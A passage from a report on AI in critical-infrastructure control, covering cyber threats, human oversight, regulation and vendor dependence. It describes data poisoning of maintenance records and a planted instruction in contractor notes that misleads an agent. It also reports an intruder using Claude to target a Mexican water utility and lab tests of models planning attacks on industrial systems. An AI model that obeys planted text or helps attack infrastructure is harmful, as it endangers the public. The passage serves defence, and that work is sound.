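Liu and colleagues also describe several obstacles. The intruder must know the grid's current connections, which change often and which outsiders normally cannot see, and must alter readings from guarded sites such as substations. The result assumes a simplified, linear model of the grid, which becomes less accurate for large systems. Finally, control-room staff usually take part in decisions, and experienced operators may notice something odd. A closed-loop model that acted directly on the estimate would remove this last obstacle.

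Engineers have since proposed several defences. Grid companies can protect enough meters to determine the grid's whole state, so that any false state would contradict at least one protected meter. In the tank example, a level sensor that the intruder cannot reach would expose the falsehood in the last row. Grid companies can also add instruments that report over a separate network, or slightly change the electrical properties of some lines so that an outsider's knowledge of the grid goes out of date.

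Learned models can help with detection because they can compare readings with past behaviour as well as with physics. A learned detector might flag that the town has never used as little as 300 cubic metres an hour on a hot evening. However, an intruder could choose false readings that resemble an ordinary day, and researchers have fooled learned detectors in simulations with small, deliberate changes to the data. A detector that checks every five minutes and is wrong 0.1 percent of the time also raises about 105 false alarms a year, probably with no real attacks in that time. It seems reasonable to use such a detector alongside the physical check, but not instead of it. False readings become a bigger problem if a learned controller replaces a person who might have doubted them.

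Intruders already falsify the data that operators see. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a group that has targeted PLCs in water, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. US agencies believe the group has links to Iran, and the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. The article doesn't mention AI in these plants, but a model using the same data could have received the same false values.

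### Corrupted training records

Falsifying a model's training records, called data poisoning, can affect every decision after the next retraining, whereas a false reading affects decisions only while the model is using it. Suppose the water company with 1,000 pumps stores one record per pump per month, or 12,000 a year, and 120 of those records come just before a failure. Someone who relabels 60 of the 120 as healthy changes 0.5 percent of the records but removes half of the examples of failure. If the retrained model then misses 60 more failures a year, its overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point.

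Poisoning can also happen by accident, as CISA and its partners point out, for instance when engineers label every repaired pump as healthy.

The usual tests can miss corrupted training data. Checking that the installed model is identical to the one that passed its tests doesn't help if the corruption came before the tests. A company that validates each new model on its latest records, as the data-centre staff did with their graphics processors, may also be testing it against corrupted data. A better test would include a fixed set of old failures that a crew confirmed by inspecting the parts, stored where nobody who edits the main archive can change them. Retraining the model occasionally, after a review, also gives an intruder fewer opportunities than letting it learn continuously from live data.

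The archive is also valuable to attackers. CISA and its partners warn that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers target their damage more precisely. They note that network diagrams and control logic stay valuable for a long time. If a grid company gives an AI supplier a copy of such data, an intruder could also learn how the grid is connected by breaking into the supplier's systems, although the copy would gradually go out of date.

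### Text that a model mistakes for an instruction

Unlike the learned valve policy, which takes in only numbers, a language-model agent takes in text, and its instructions arrive in the same form as the documents it has to read. In prompt injection, someone places text where the model will find it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. Suppose an outsider adds a sentence to a contractor's notes saying that the tank must stay at 30 percent until further notice, and the agent reads those notes while preparing the tank for inspection. A conventional script that extracts only the inspection date would ignore the sentence, but the agent might include it in its plan.

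Forged notes fool people too, though an operator who found this one odd could phone the contractor. Developers train language models to resist planted instructions, but the training is not reliable enough for a plant to depend on. If the agent can only propose a setpoint, an operator can still ask why the tank should stay so low.

An agent that only gives advice can still do harm by wasting the operator's time. In the earlier example of a small leak, the operator had 10 minutes and needed 8. If an outsider plants text that leads a diagnostic agent to blame the level sensor, and the operator spends 5 minutes checking it, the isolating valve closes 3 minutes too late.

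A plant can reduce this risk by dividing the work between two programs. One reads outside documents and passes on only fixed items, such as a pump number and a date. The other can act but never receives the original text. This keeps instructions written in a document from reaching the program that can act, though a false date could still get through.

### Links to suppliers

CISA and its partners say that some industrial devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work. They are particularly concerned about AI that opens a new route into the plant from outside. A closed-loop model in a supplier's cloud needs such a route to send its decisions back, and an intruder might use the same route.

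An outsider could also attack through a supplier's update service. In the earlier example, 200 towns run the same learned valve policy on separate equipment. Someone who altered the next update could reach all 200, and each town would see what looked like a normal new version. Conventional control software has the same weakness, but a malicious change is easier to find in its code than among the numbers of a retrained policy.

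CISA and its partners advise owners to ask whether a product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. They also want suppliers to disclose how they have built AI into a product and where they host the model. An owner who does not know that a pump controller sends data to a cloud service cannot decide whether to block that transfer.

### Attackers who use AI themselves

AI can also help someone attack a plant that has no AI, mainly by shortening the preparation. Many plants install security updates only during planned outages. Suppose a plant does this every 90 days, and a supplier releases a fix for a newly found flaw at a random point in that period. If attackers need 30 days to develop a way to exploit the flaw, they have an average of 20 days to use it before the plant installs the fix. If AI cuts their preparation to 2 days, the average rises to 43 days.

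Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an early real case at the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown intruder entered the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for much of the work. The intruder had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but within hours Claude identified a system connected to the utility's OT as a valuable target. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls. The AI used known methods, but it reduced days or weeks of software development to hours. Dragos concludes that preventive barriers alone will become less effective, but it sells OT monitoring and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

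In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write programs aimed at a widely used family of PLCs. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) says AI dramatically reduces the time and expertise needed to write such programs, but gives no figure. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably exploring targets and preparing for later disruption.

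Two companies have tested what current models can do:

| | Booz Allen | Frenos |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment | Simulated industrial systems |
| What the models received | Network boundaries and general directions | Details of the target, starting access, possible actions and goal |
| Task | Reach eight goals, including moving a robotic arm | Draw up complete attack plans |
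| Result | Reached all eight | Three of ten models succeeded in about 90 percent of attempts, the rest in 36 percent or fewer |
| Human role | Approved risky steps | Supplied the information |

Help Net Security reports that in one of the consultancy Booz Allen's tests, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The Greek outlet Infocom notes that the findings are preliminary and that the effect on a real plant would depend on its design and mechanical safeguards. Booz Allen chose the goals and the setting and did not name the models. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* argues that others would therefore need to repeat the tests to see how widely the results apply. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* reports that the company also sells a product that diverts AI attackers from real systems.

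The Frenos tests are further from a real attack. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company ran 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans, also with unnamed models. Some plans left out important steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. Frenos did not show that a model could find a real plant, break in and carry out a plan by itself. The company sells simulated security assessments of industrial networks, so it too benefits if plant owners take the threat seriously.

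Even with these limits, the 16-minute run is a useful warning about response times. If a plant's staff need 5 minutes to notice an intruder, 15 to work out what is happening and 5 to disconnect the equipment, they finish 9 minutes too late. Owners may therefore want software that disconnects devices without approval, but that software could also lock out an operator during an emergency.

Barriers that staff set up in advance work without anyone having to react. In Booz Allen's tests, firewalls and separate network zones slowed the models, and a local setting on one motor prevented a remote start, although the models often found another route. NSA and the other agencies also put ordinary preparation first: listing every PLC, installing critical updates, keeping the controllers off the internet and strengthening access controls.

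## Who operates the plant when software makes the decisions?

Suppose the tank runs dry on a hot evening because a learned model chose a setpoint of 25 percent. Four parties helped to operate the tank that evening. The owner had asked for lower electricity bills, and the supplier had trained the model on mild summers. The integrator, a firm that combines products from several makers into one plant, had left the PLC's permitted range at 20 to 90 percent. The operator on shift, the only one of the four in the control room, could have overruled the model but was busy with other machines.

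When an operator chose the setpoint, it was fairly easy to find out who had made a decision and why. Once a model chooses it, five responsibilities no longer all belong to one person: setting the goals, choosing the actions, being able to stop them, understanding them afterwards and answering for them.

### Five jobs in two control rooms

The table shows who does these jobs in two cases. The first is an advisory tool, such as the real-time decision support that ERCOT describes for the Texas grid, which leaves decisions to operators. The second is a closed-loop controller, such as the one at Yokkaichi, which took over two valves that operators used to adjust by hand.

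| Job | Advisory tool on a grid | Closed-loop controller in a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Grid company, under reliability rules; the tool's developer decides which errors to penalise | Owner; the vendor's engineers help turn the goals into a reward |
| Choosing actions | Operator, often from options the tool has ranked | Learned policy, within the owner's written limits |
| Stopping them | Operator, by ignoring the advice | Operator, by switching the AI off; interlocks and the safety system |
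| Understanding them afterwards | Operator for the action, developer for the advice | Vendor for the policy, owner for the plant's records |
| Answering for them | Grid company and, for conduct on shift, the operator | Owner to the authorities and the public; vendor to the owner, under their contract |

The developer does part of the first job, far from the control room, by choosing how the model weighs errors in training. Suppose demand on the three-generator grid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 160 and 185 megawatts. A model trained to treat errors in both directions alike will forecast the middle, 172.5. If being a megawatt short costs nine times as much as having one to spare, the best forecast is 182.5, the level that demand stays below nine times out of ten. An operator who sees only the forecast cannot tell which weighting the developer chose.

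The integrator often sets the limits and the fallback, and so determines what the operator can stop. At Yokkaichi, Yokogawa was both vendor and integrator. If a model runs in the cloud, an outage at its host can stop the controller, though the host usually knows nothing about the valves.

Responsibility can end up with someone who had little control. In the advisory case, the operator's name is in the log for every action, including those based on advice they had no time to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. In the closed-loop case, nobody on shift chose the valve position, so the owner who accepted the controller has to answer questions about it.

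### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators in process plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person left in the control room of a conventionally automated plant may be badly placed to help. Designers see people as unreliable, so they automate every task they understand well enough to specify. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator's main jobs are then to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

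Research on lookouts and radar operators found that people's attention to a display where almost nothing happens slips within about half an hour. Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the owner installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Taking over from the software requires an up-to-date picture of the process and skills that fade without use. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over because an alarm has sounded doesn't have that time, and the process is probably doing something unusual.

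Bainbridge also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely practice manual control.

The operators at Yokkaichi used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes, or 32 times in an eight-hour shift. An operator working 200 shifts a year would have made about 6,400 rounds of adjustments. If the AI controlled the valves except during one manual shift a month, shared among five crews, each crew would make about 77 rounds a year. That may be enough to remember which way to turn the valves, but it seems unlikely to teach a crew how the column behaves when snow, a change in the feedstock and a shortage of waste heat arrive together.

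### Evidence from laboratories and simulators

Experiments support much of Bainbridge's argument, though few of them took place in control rooms. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. The problem largely disappeared when they had only the gauges to watch, so it seems to arise only when people have other work to do and the automation has a steady record of success, as in a busy control room with a good AI model.

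Advice can also make people worse at noticing things for themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some students in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, these students responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the other instruments showed was wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

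An experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) was closer to plant control. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system using a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make wrong diagnoses in training checked its later ones more thoroughly. This suggests that plant drills should include wrong advice from the software as well as equipment failures.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but made people worse at coping when the automation failed. This harm became more likely once the automation moved from presenting information to choosing what to do. A forecast of how much charge the Texas batteries will hold presents information, while a recommended action involves choosing what to do, even though both are advisory.

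However, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find this trade-off when they tested licensed crews in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator. Trained crews who know their plant and can check one another may cope better than students who have just learned a task. Simulator studies also involve few crews, so they can miss a moderate effect. This result is probably a better guide than the student experiments for a large, well-staffed control room, but it is less reassuring for a small waterworks with one person on duty.

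The best evidence on skill loss comes from other professions. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures without the automation. In colonoscopy, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish clinics introduced it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The clinics did not assign patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

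Both studies suggest that plant operators would lose judgement before they lost the ability to use the controls. A plant could test this cheaply by giving its operators the same simulated fault every year and recording how long they take to diagnose it.

### Agents and the people who supervise them

Language-model agents may make supervision harder, because they give the operator more to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to these agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning, calls to other programs and messages to other agents, often faster than a person can follow. The user has to work on a task and supervise the agent at the same time. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The limit of 30 proper reviews an hour, calculated earlier,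 is for an operator who stays alert throughout.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how experienced software developers took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. An operator who reads "lower the tank for Thursday's inspection" might likewise approve the plan without opening the list of setpoints below it.

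The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers train language models partly on people's reactions, so careless approval can lead a model to produce poor work. A learned controller in an advisory trial has a similar weakness. If engineers retrain it by treating every accepted setpoint as correct, operators who accept everything will reinforce its mistakes.

Most of the evidence in this position paper comes from office work and programming, and the paper describes some of the evidence on lasting mental effects as preliminary. Control rooms have advantages that offices lack, such as formal training, simulators and instruments that show the physical result of a bad decision. The argument about volume still applies to control rooms, because certification does not make operators read faster.

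Mitchell and colleagues draw several remedies from earlier research but do not test them in a plant. They say developers should add pauses at important decisions and help a returning user catch up on what the agent has done. Employers should rotate supervisors, train them to notice fatigue, and give them work that preserves their skills. For the tank, the agent might show the lowest level it expects and the evening's forecast demand before asking for approval, and the operator might prepare every fifth inspection without the agent.

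### Does advice become the decision?

Anna Corsaro's warning that a recommendation tool can gradually become the real decision-maker is plausible, because operators have incentives to accept its advice. They have to explain the extra cost if they reject good advice, but can point to the model's recommendation if they accept bad advice. Accepting is also quicker, especially if it takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason.

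The rate at which operators accept a model's advice is a poor test of whether they are still checking it. If a model is wrong 5 times in 1,000 and a careful operator catches 3 of those errors, the operator accepts 99.7 percent of its advice, while someone who clicks "accept" every time accepts 100 percent. A manager could easily read both figures as proof that the model is good.

A more direct test is to add deliberately wrong recommendations that the software will not carry out even if the operator approves them. If the company spreads 20 of these over a few months, the careful operator should catch about 12 and the other none. Airport security companies test their staff this way by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. The company should tell operators that the tests exist and suspend the tests during real trouble.

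People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, according to Mitchell and colleagues. The waterworks could ask the operator to enter a setpoint before showing the model's. This takes longer, so it may work better for a sample of the hour's 80 decisions than for all of them.

Operators don't always come to accept the AI's decisions out of habit. The vendor and customer themselves report that several operators at Yokkaichi still questioned the AI's moves after six months of entering its proposals by hand. A better measure of habit's effect would be how many of them would object now, after more than four years of routine use.

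Decisions do not necessarily get worse when operators always accept the model's advice. If operators used to choose badly in one case out of 50 and the model does so in one out of 200, always accepting its advice reduces errors. But the operators are then no longer checking the advice, so the owner should treat the tool as closed-loop AI and fit the limits and fallback that such a system needs.

### Less work and retiring staff

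Control-room staff have more to monitor than they used to, and AI can take over some of that work. CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, set up a working group on AI in grid operation in 2022. It lists data overload, unfamiliar operating conditions and operators' growing mental workload among the problems that machine learning could help with. The 18 combined experiments support this for routine work. Operators with fewer routine adjustments to make have more time to notice other problems, and tired operators who do everything by hand also make mistakes.

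The time saved can improve safety if the owner lets the operator use it to inspect equipment or practise on a simulator. If the owner instead gives the operator twice as many machines, the workload returns without the practice that the earlier work provided.

Only some AI systems can preserve the knowledge of operators who are about to retire, though suppliers often say AI can do this. A model fitted to past operators' moves keeps a version of what they did. The Yokkaichi policy learned on a simulator instead, so most of what it contains is new. Veteran operators influenced its training by judging its proposals, but a trainee cannot read their reasons in the finished policy.

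A language model that searches old shift notes and repair records could help a trainee more directly, but it can find only what people wrote down. If a technician booked an extra visit because of a rattle and didn't record the reason, the model can't find it. A company that wants to keep such knowledge has to interview people and write up their reasons before they leave, with or without AI. Somebody then has to check that the software's answers are still right for the present equipment.

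### What the law requires in late 2026

#### Certified and licensed operators

In North America, NERC's legally binding standards require grid companies to fill their real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by examination and keep through further training. NERC also defines an operating instruction as a command from operating personnel, so a software recommendation becomes one only when a person issues it. In its white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC says the operator should have the final input.

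A white paper is not a binding standard, and "final input" could mean an hour of study or a single click. Final input also cannot be required for every action on a grid, because automatic generation control has long adjusted generators' output every few seconds without approval. Replacing its written formula with a learned model would not take any decisions away from the operator, but it would make the signals harder to check. People who run the grid itself need the certificates, but people who supervise a power station or a fleet of home batteries do not, even if the fleet is as large as a power station.

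US nuclear rules have long been stricter. Only a licensed operator may manipulate a reactor's controls, and anything else that could change its power requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Operators must also requalify regularly. Advisory AI fits these rules fairly easily, but a learned controller that moved control rods by itself would need far more justification than the one at Yokkaichi.

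Under federal guidelines from 1999, US states are to require a certificate from everyone who makes process control decisions that affect public health through the quality or quantity of drinking water. A learned model that chooses the coagulant dose makes this kind of decision, but it can't be certified. In practice, a certified operator remains responsible for the plant. The guidelines leave open how closely that operator must monitor each dose.

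#### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the AI system as well as the operator. Its AI Act classifies some uses as high-risk, including "safety components" in the management and operation of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. Sharma and Pursiainen describe these as components whose failure could endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service.

The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, narrow this somewhat. They describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, and give the monitoring of water pressure as an example. By that description:

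- A learned detector that shuts the isolating valve when the pipe below the tank splits is probably a safety component.
- The model that chooses the tank's setpoint is a harder case. Its failure can leave a town without water, but its purpose is ordinary operation.
- A demand forecast that only advises is probably outside, unless a protective function depends on it.
- A controller like the one at Yokkaichi would not come under this entry, because making synthetic rubber is not one of the listed services.

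The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed even if the technical standards are late again.

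A high-risk system that enters service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply. A private water company could install a learned controller in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years. The company would want to know whether retraining counts as a significant design change, since a controller that nobody retrains will gradually drift.

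The Act does not ban fully automated operation. As Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate, build in limits that the system cannot override. The people who oversee it need competence, training and authority. They must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard it and intervene, and must stay aware of the tendency to trust the output too much. The company using the system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

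These duties are sensible, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules do little to show whether a person can meet them at each decision. The Omnibus also relaxed the general duty to teach staff about AI, so employers must support their learning but need not guarantee a particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the specific competence and training requirements for users of high-risk systems remain. The Act would give the operator with 80 approvals an hour a right to training and a means of stopping the system, but it sets no limit on the number of approvals.

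#### Machinery and defective software

Different rules apply to AI built into machines. Under the original Act, a safety component that uses machine learning might have had to comply with both the AI Act and the EU Machinery Regulation. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus removed this overlap by moving machinery to another part of the Act's list of product laws, so most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

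From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A guard that keeps learning when to stop a robot would clearly need this assessment. The wording is less clear about a model that engineers train once and then freeze, which is how plants normally install learned controllers.

The EU has also changed who can be held liable for harm through its new Product Liability Directive, which counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. Someone injured because of defective control software can claim against its maker, and courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. The directive covers harm to individuals, so a factory that loses a week's production still depends on its contract with the vendor for compensation.

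### Can anyone reconstruct the decision?

These duties are hard to enforce if nobody knows which AI systems a utility runs. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the order covers gas, water and electric companies. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) mentions facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses, and none of these three involves sending commands to a plant.

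The utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to file their first reports. The order requires an inventory, although people call it an audit, and it contains no findings about particular systems. The commission will use the answers to decide what further rules it needs. Its staff described a failed or misconfigured AI system in critical infrastructure as a new category of risk, according to WXXI News. Its chairman also said that some uses may bring net benefits to customers.

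Connecticut may open a similar inquiry. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the utility regulator for one. They want details of each AI system, including maintenance technology in power plants, as well as the level of human oversight, the rules for its use and the outside vendors involved. The attorney general said that the utilities clearly use AI but that the extent is not public.

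An inventory can show that a model exists but not why it acted. The expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI system's actions, but this was an informed opinion rather than a survey result, so it cannot support a figure for how common the problem is.

For a learned valve or setpoint model, much of the problem is easy to fix. The company needs to store the readings, the model's version, the setpoint the model requested and the one the PLC used. At one decision every ten minutes and 20 values per decision, that is only 2,880 numbers a day. An engineer can then run the same version on the same readings and confirm that it would request 25 percent, unless the vendor has deleted that version.

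For an advisory tool, the company also needs a record of what the operator saw and did. Without it, the company can't tell whether the operator agreed with the advice, never opened it or reached the same conclusion alone. For a language-model agent, the company also needs a record of each document the agent read and each reply it received from another program. The agent's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions.

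### Control from a distance

Aker BP plans to run Yggdrasil, a group of oil and gas fields in the Norwegian North Sea, from a control room on land in Stavanger. Production is due to start in 2027. One of the platforms, Munin, is designed to work without a permanent crew.

An operator in Stavanger can choose the same valve setting as one on the platform, and conventional controllers can hold it, so remote operation does not by itself give any decisions to a learned model. But remote operation changes two of the five jobs. The operator depends on a communications link to stop anything, and cannot walk over to a pump to check whether a vibration reading is correct. More cameras and independent sensors can make up for some of this, if the remote operators have time to monitor them.

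Remote operation also makes it easier to share staff, since operators in one control room can look after several platforms. This is efficient in an ordinary week, but when a storm disturbs all the platforms at once, the operators face the same problem as the person who took over 20 pumps.

### Dependence on the vendor

An owner can have every legal responsibility for a controller and still be unable to run or repair it alone. How much the owner needs from the vendor varies a lot with the type of controller:

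| Controller | To keep it running | To change it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional-integral formula | Two constants and a setpoint | An engineer |
| Model predictive control | The program, its licence and the plant model | An engineer who understands the model |
| Learned policy on site | The finished policy and a computer to run it | The simulator, the reward and the training software |
| Language model in the cloud | The host's continued service | The host's cooperation |

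If the vendor goes bankrupt, a learned policy on the plant's own computer can keep running. But when the plant changes, for example because mineral scale has narrowed the inlet pipe, nobody can retrain the policy. An owner can reduce this risk by having an independent party hold the simulator, the reward function and the training software, under an agreement that lets the owner use them if the vendor closes. Somebody also has to test them occasionally, because training software that worked in 2026 may not run in 2031.

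A vendor that stays in business can still change the product. Companies that host language models regularly retire old versions, and a new version that does better on average may handle one plant's documents worse. The owner then has to repeat the tests on the vendor's schedule. The contract can require notice and a period when both versions are available. For closed-loop control, the owner should be able to refuse an update altogether.

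Equipment can keep running when it loses its link to the supplier. When a cyberattack disabled a satellite network in February 2022, the German manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines. The turbines kept producing electricity under their own automatic control, much as the tank's PLC holds its last setpoint. Restoring the connections took weeks, during which a remote model could not have sent the turbines anything.

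Governments can also interrupt a service. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on the Indian refiner Nayara Energy, Microsoft suspended the company's access to services such as email. It restored them within about a week, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. These were office systems, and the refinery did not depend on them for control. But few plant owners would have considered that a European decision could cut off an Indian company's service from an American supplier.

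Lithuania acted on the same concern in 2024, when it passed a law barring suppliers from countries it considers a threat, notably China, from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery sites. The law removes one route for a hostile command, but it may also prevent suppliers from making remote repairs, and it does not remove software they have already installed. If a site used a learned controller, the owner would also have to ask who trained it and who can update it.

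### Jobs and staffing

Few studies have measured how learned control affects the number of people in a plant. The accounts of Yokkaichi and of California's outage reviews do not report how staffing changed.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects fewer jobs for power-plant and water-treatment operators over the next decade and gives automation as one reason. The projection does not separate the effects of learned models from those of conventional equipment or plant closures, and it does not estimate how many operators a plant needs in an emergency.

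Staffing is worth measuring by shift as well as by year. Suppose a plant goes from four operators per shift to two after a controller takes over 20 pumps and blowers. Two may be plenty on ordinary days. But if the controller fails and each operator can properly handle seven machines, two operators can cover only 14 of the 20, while four could have covered them all. The monthly accounts show the saving but not this shortfall, which matters only when the controller fails.
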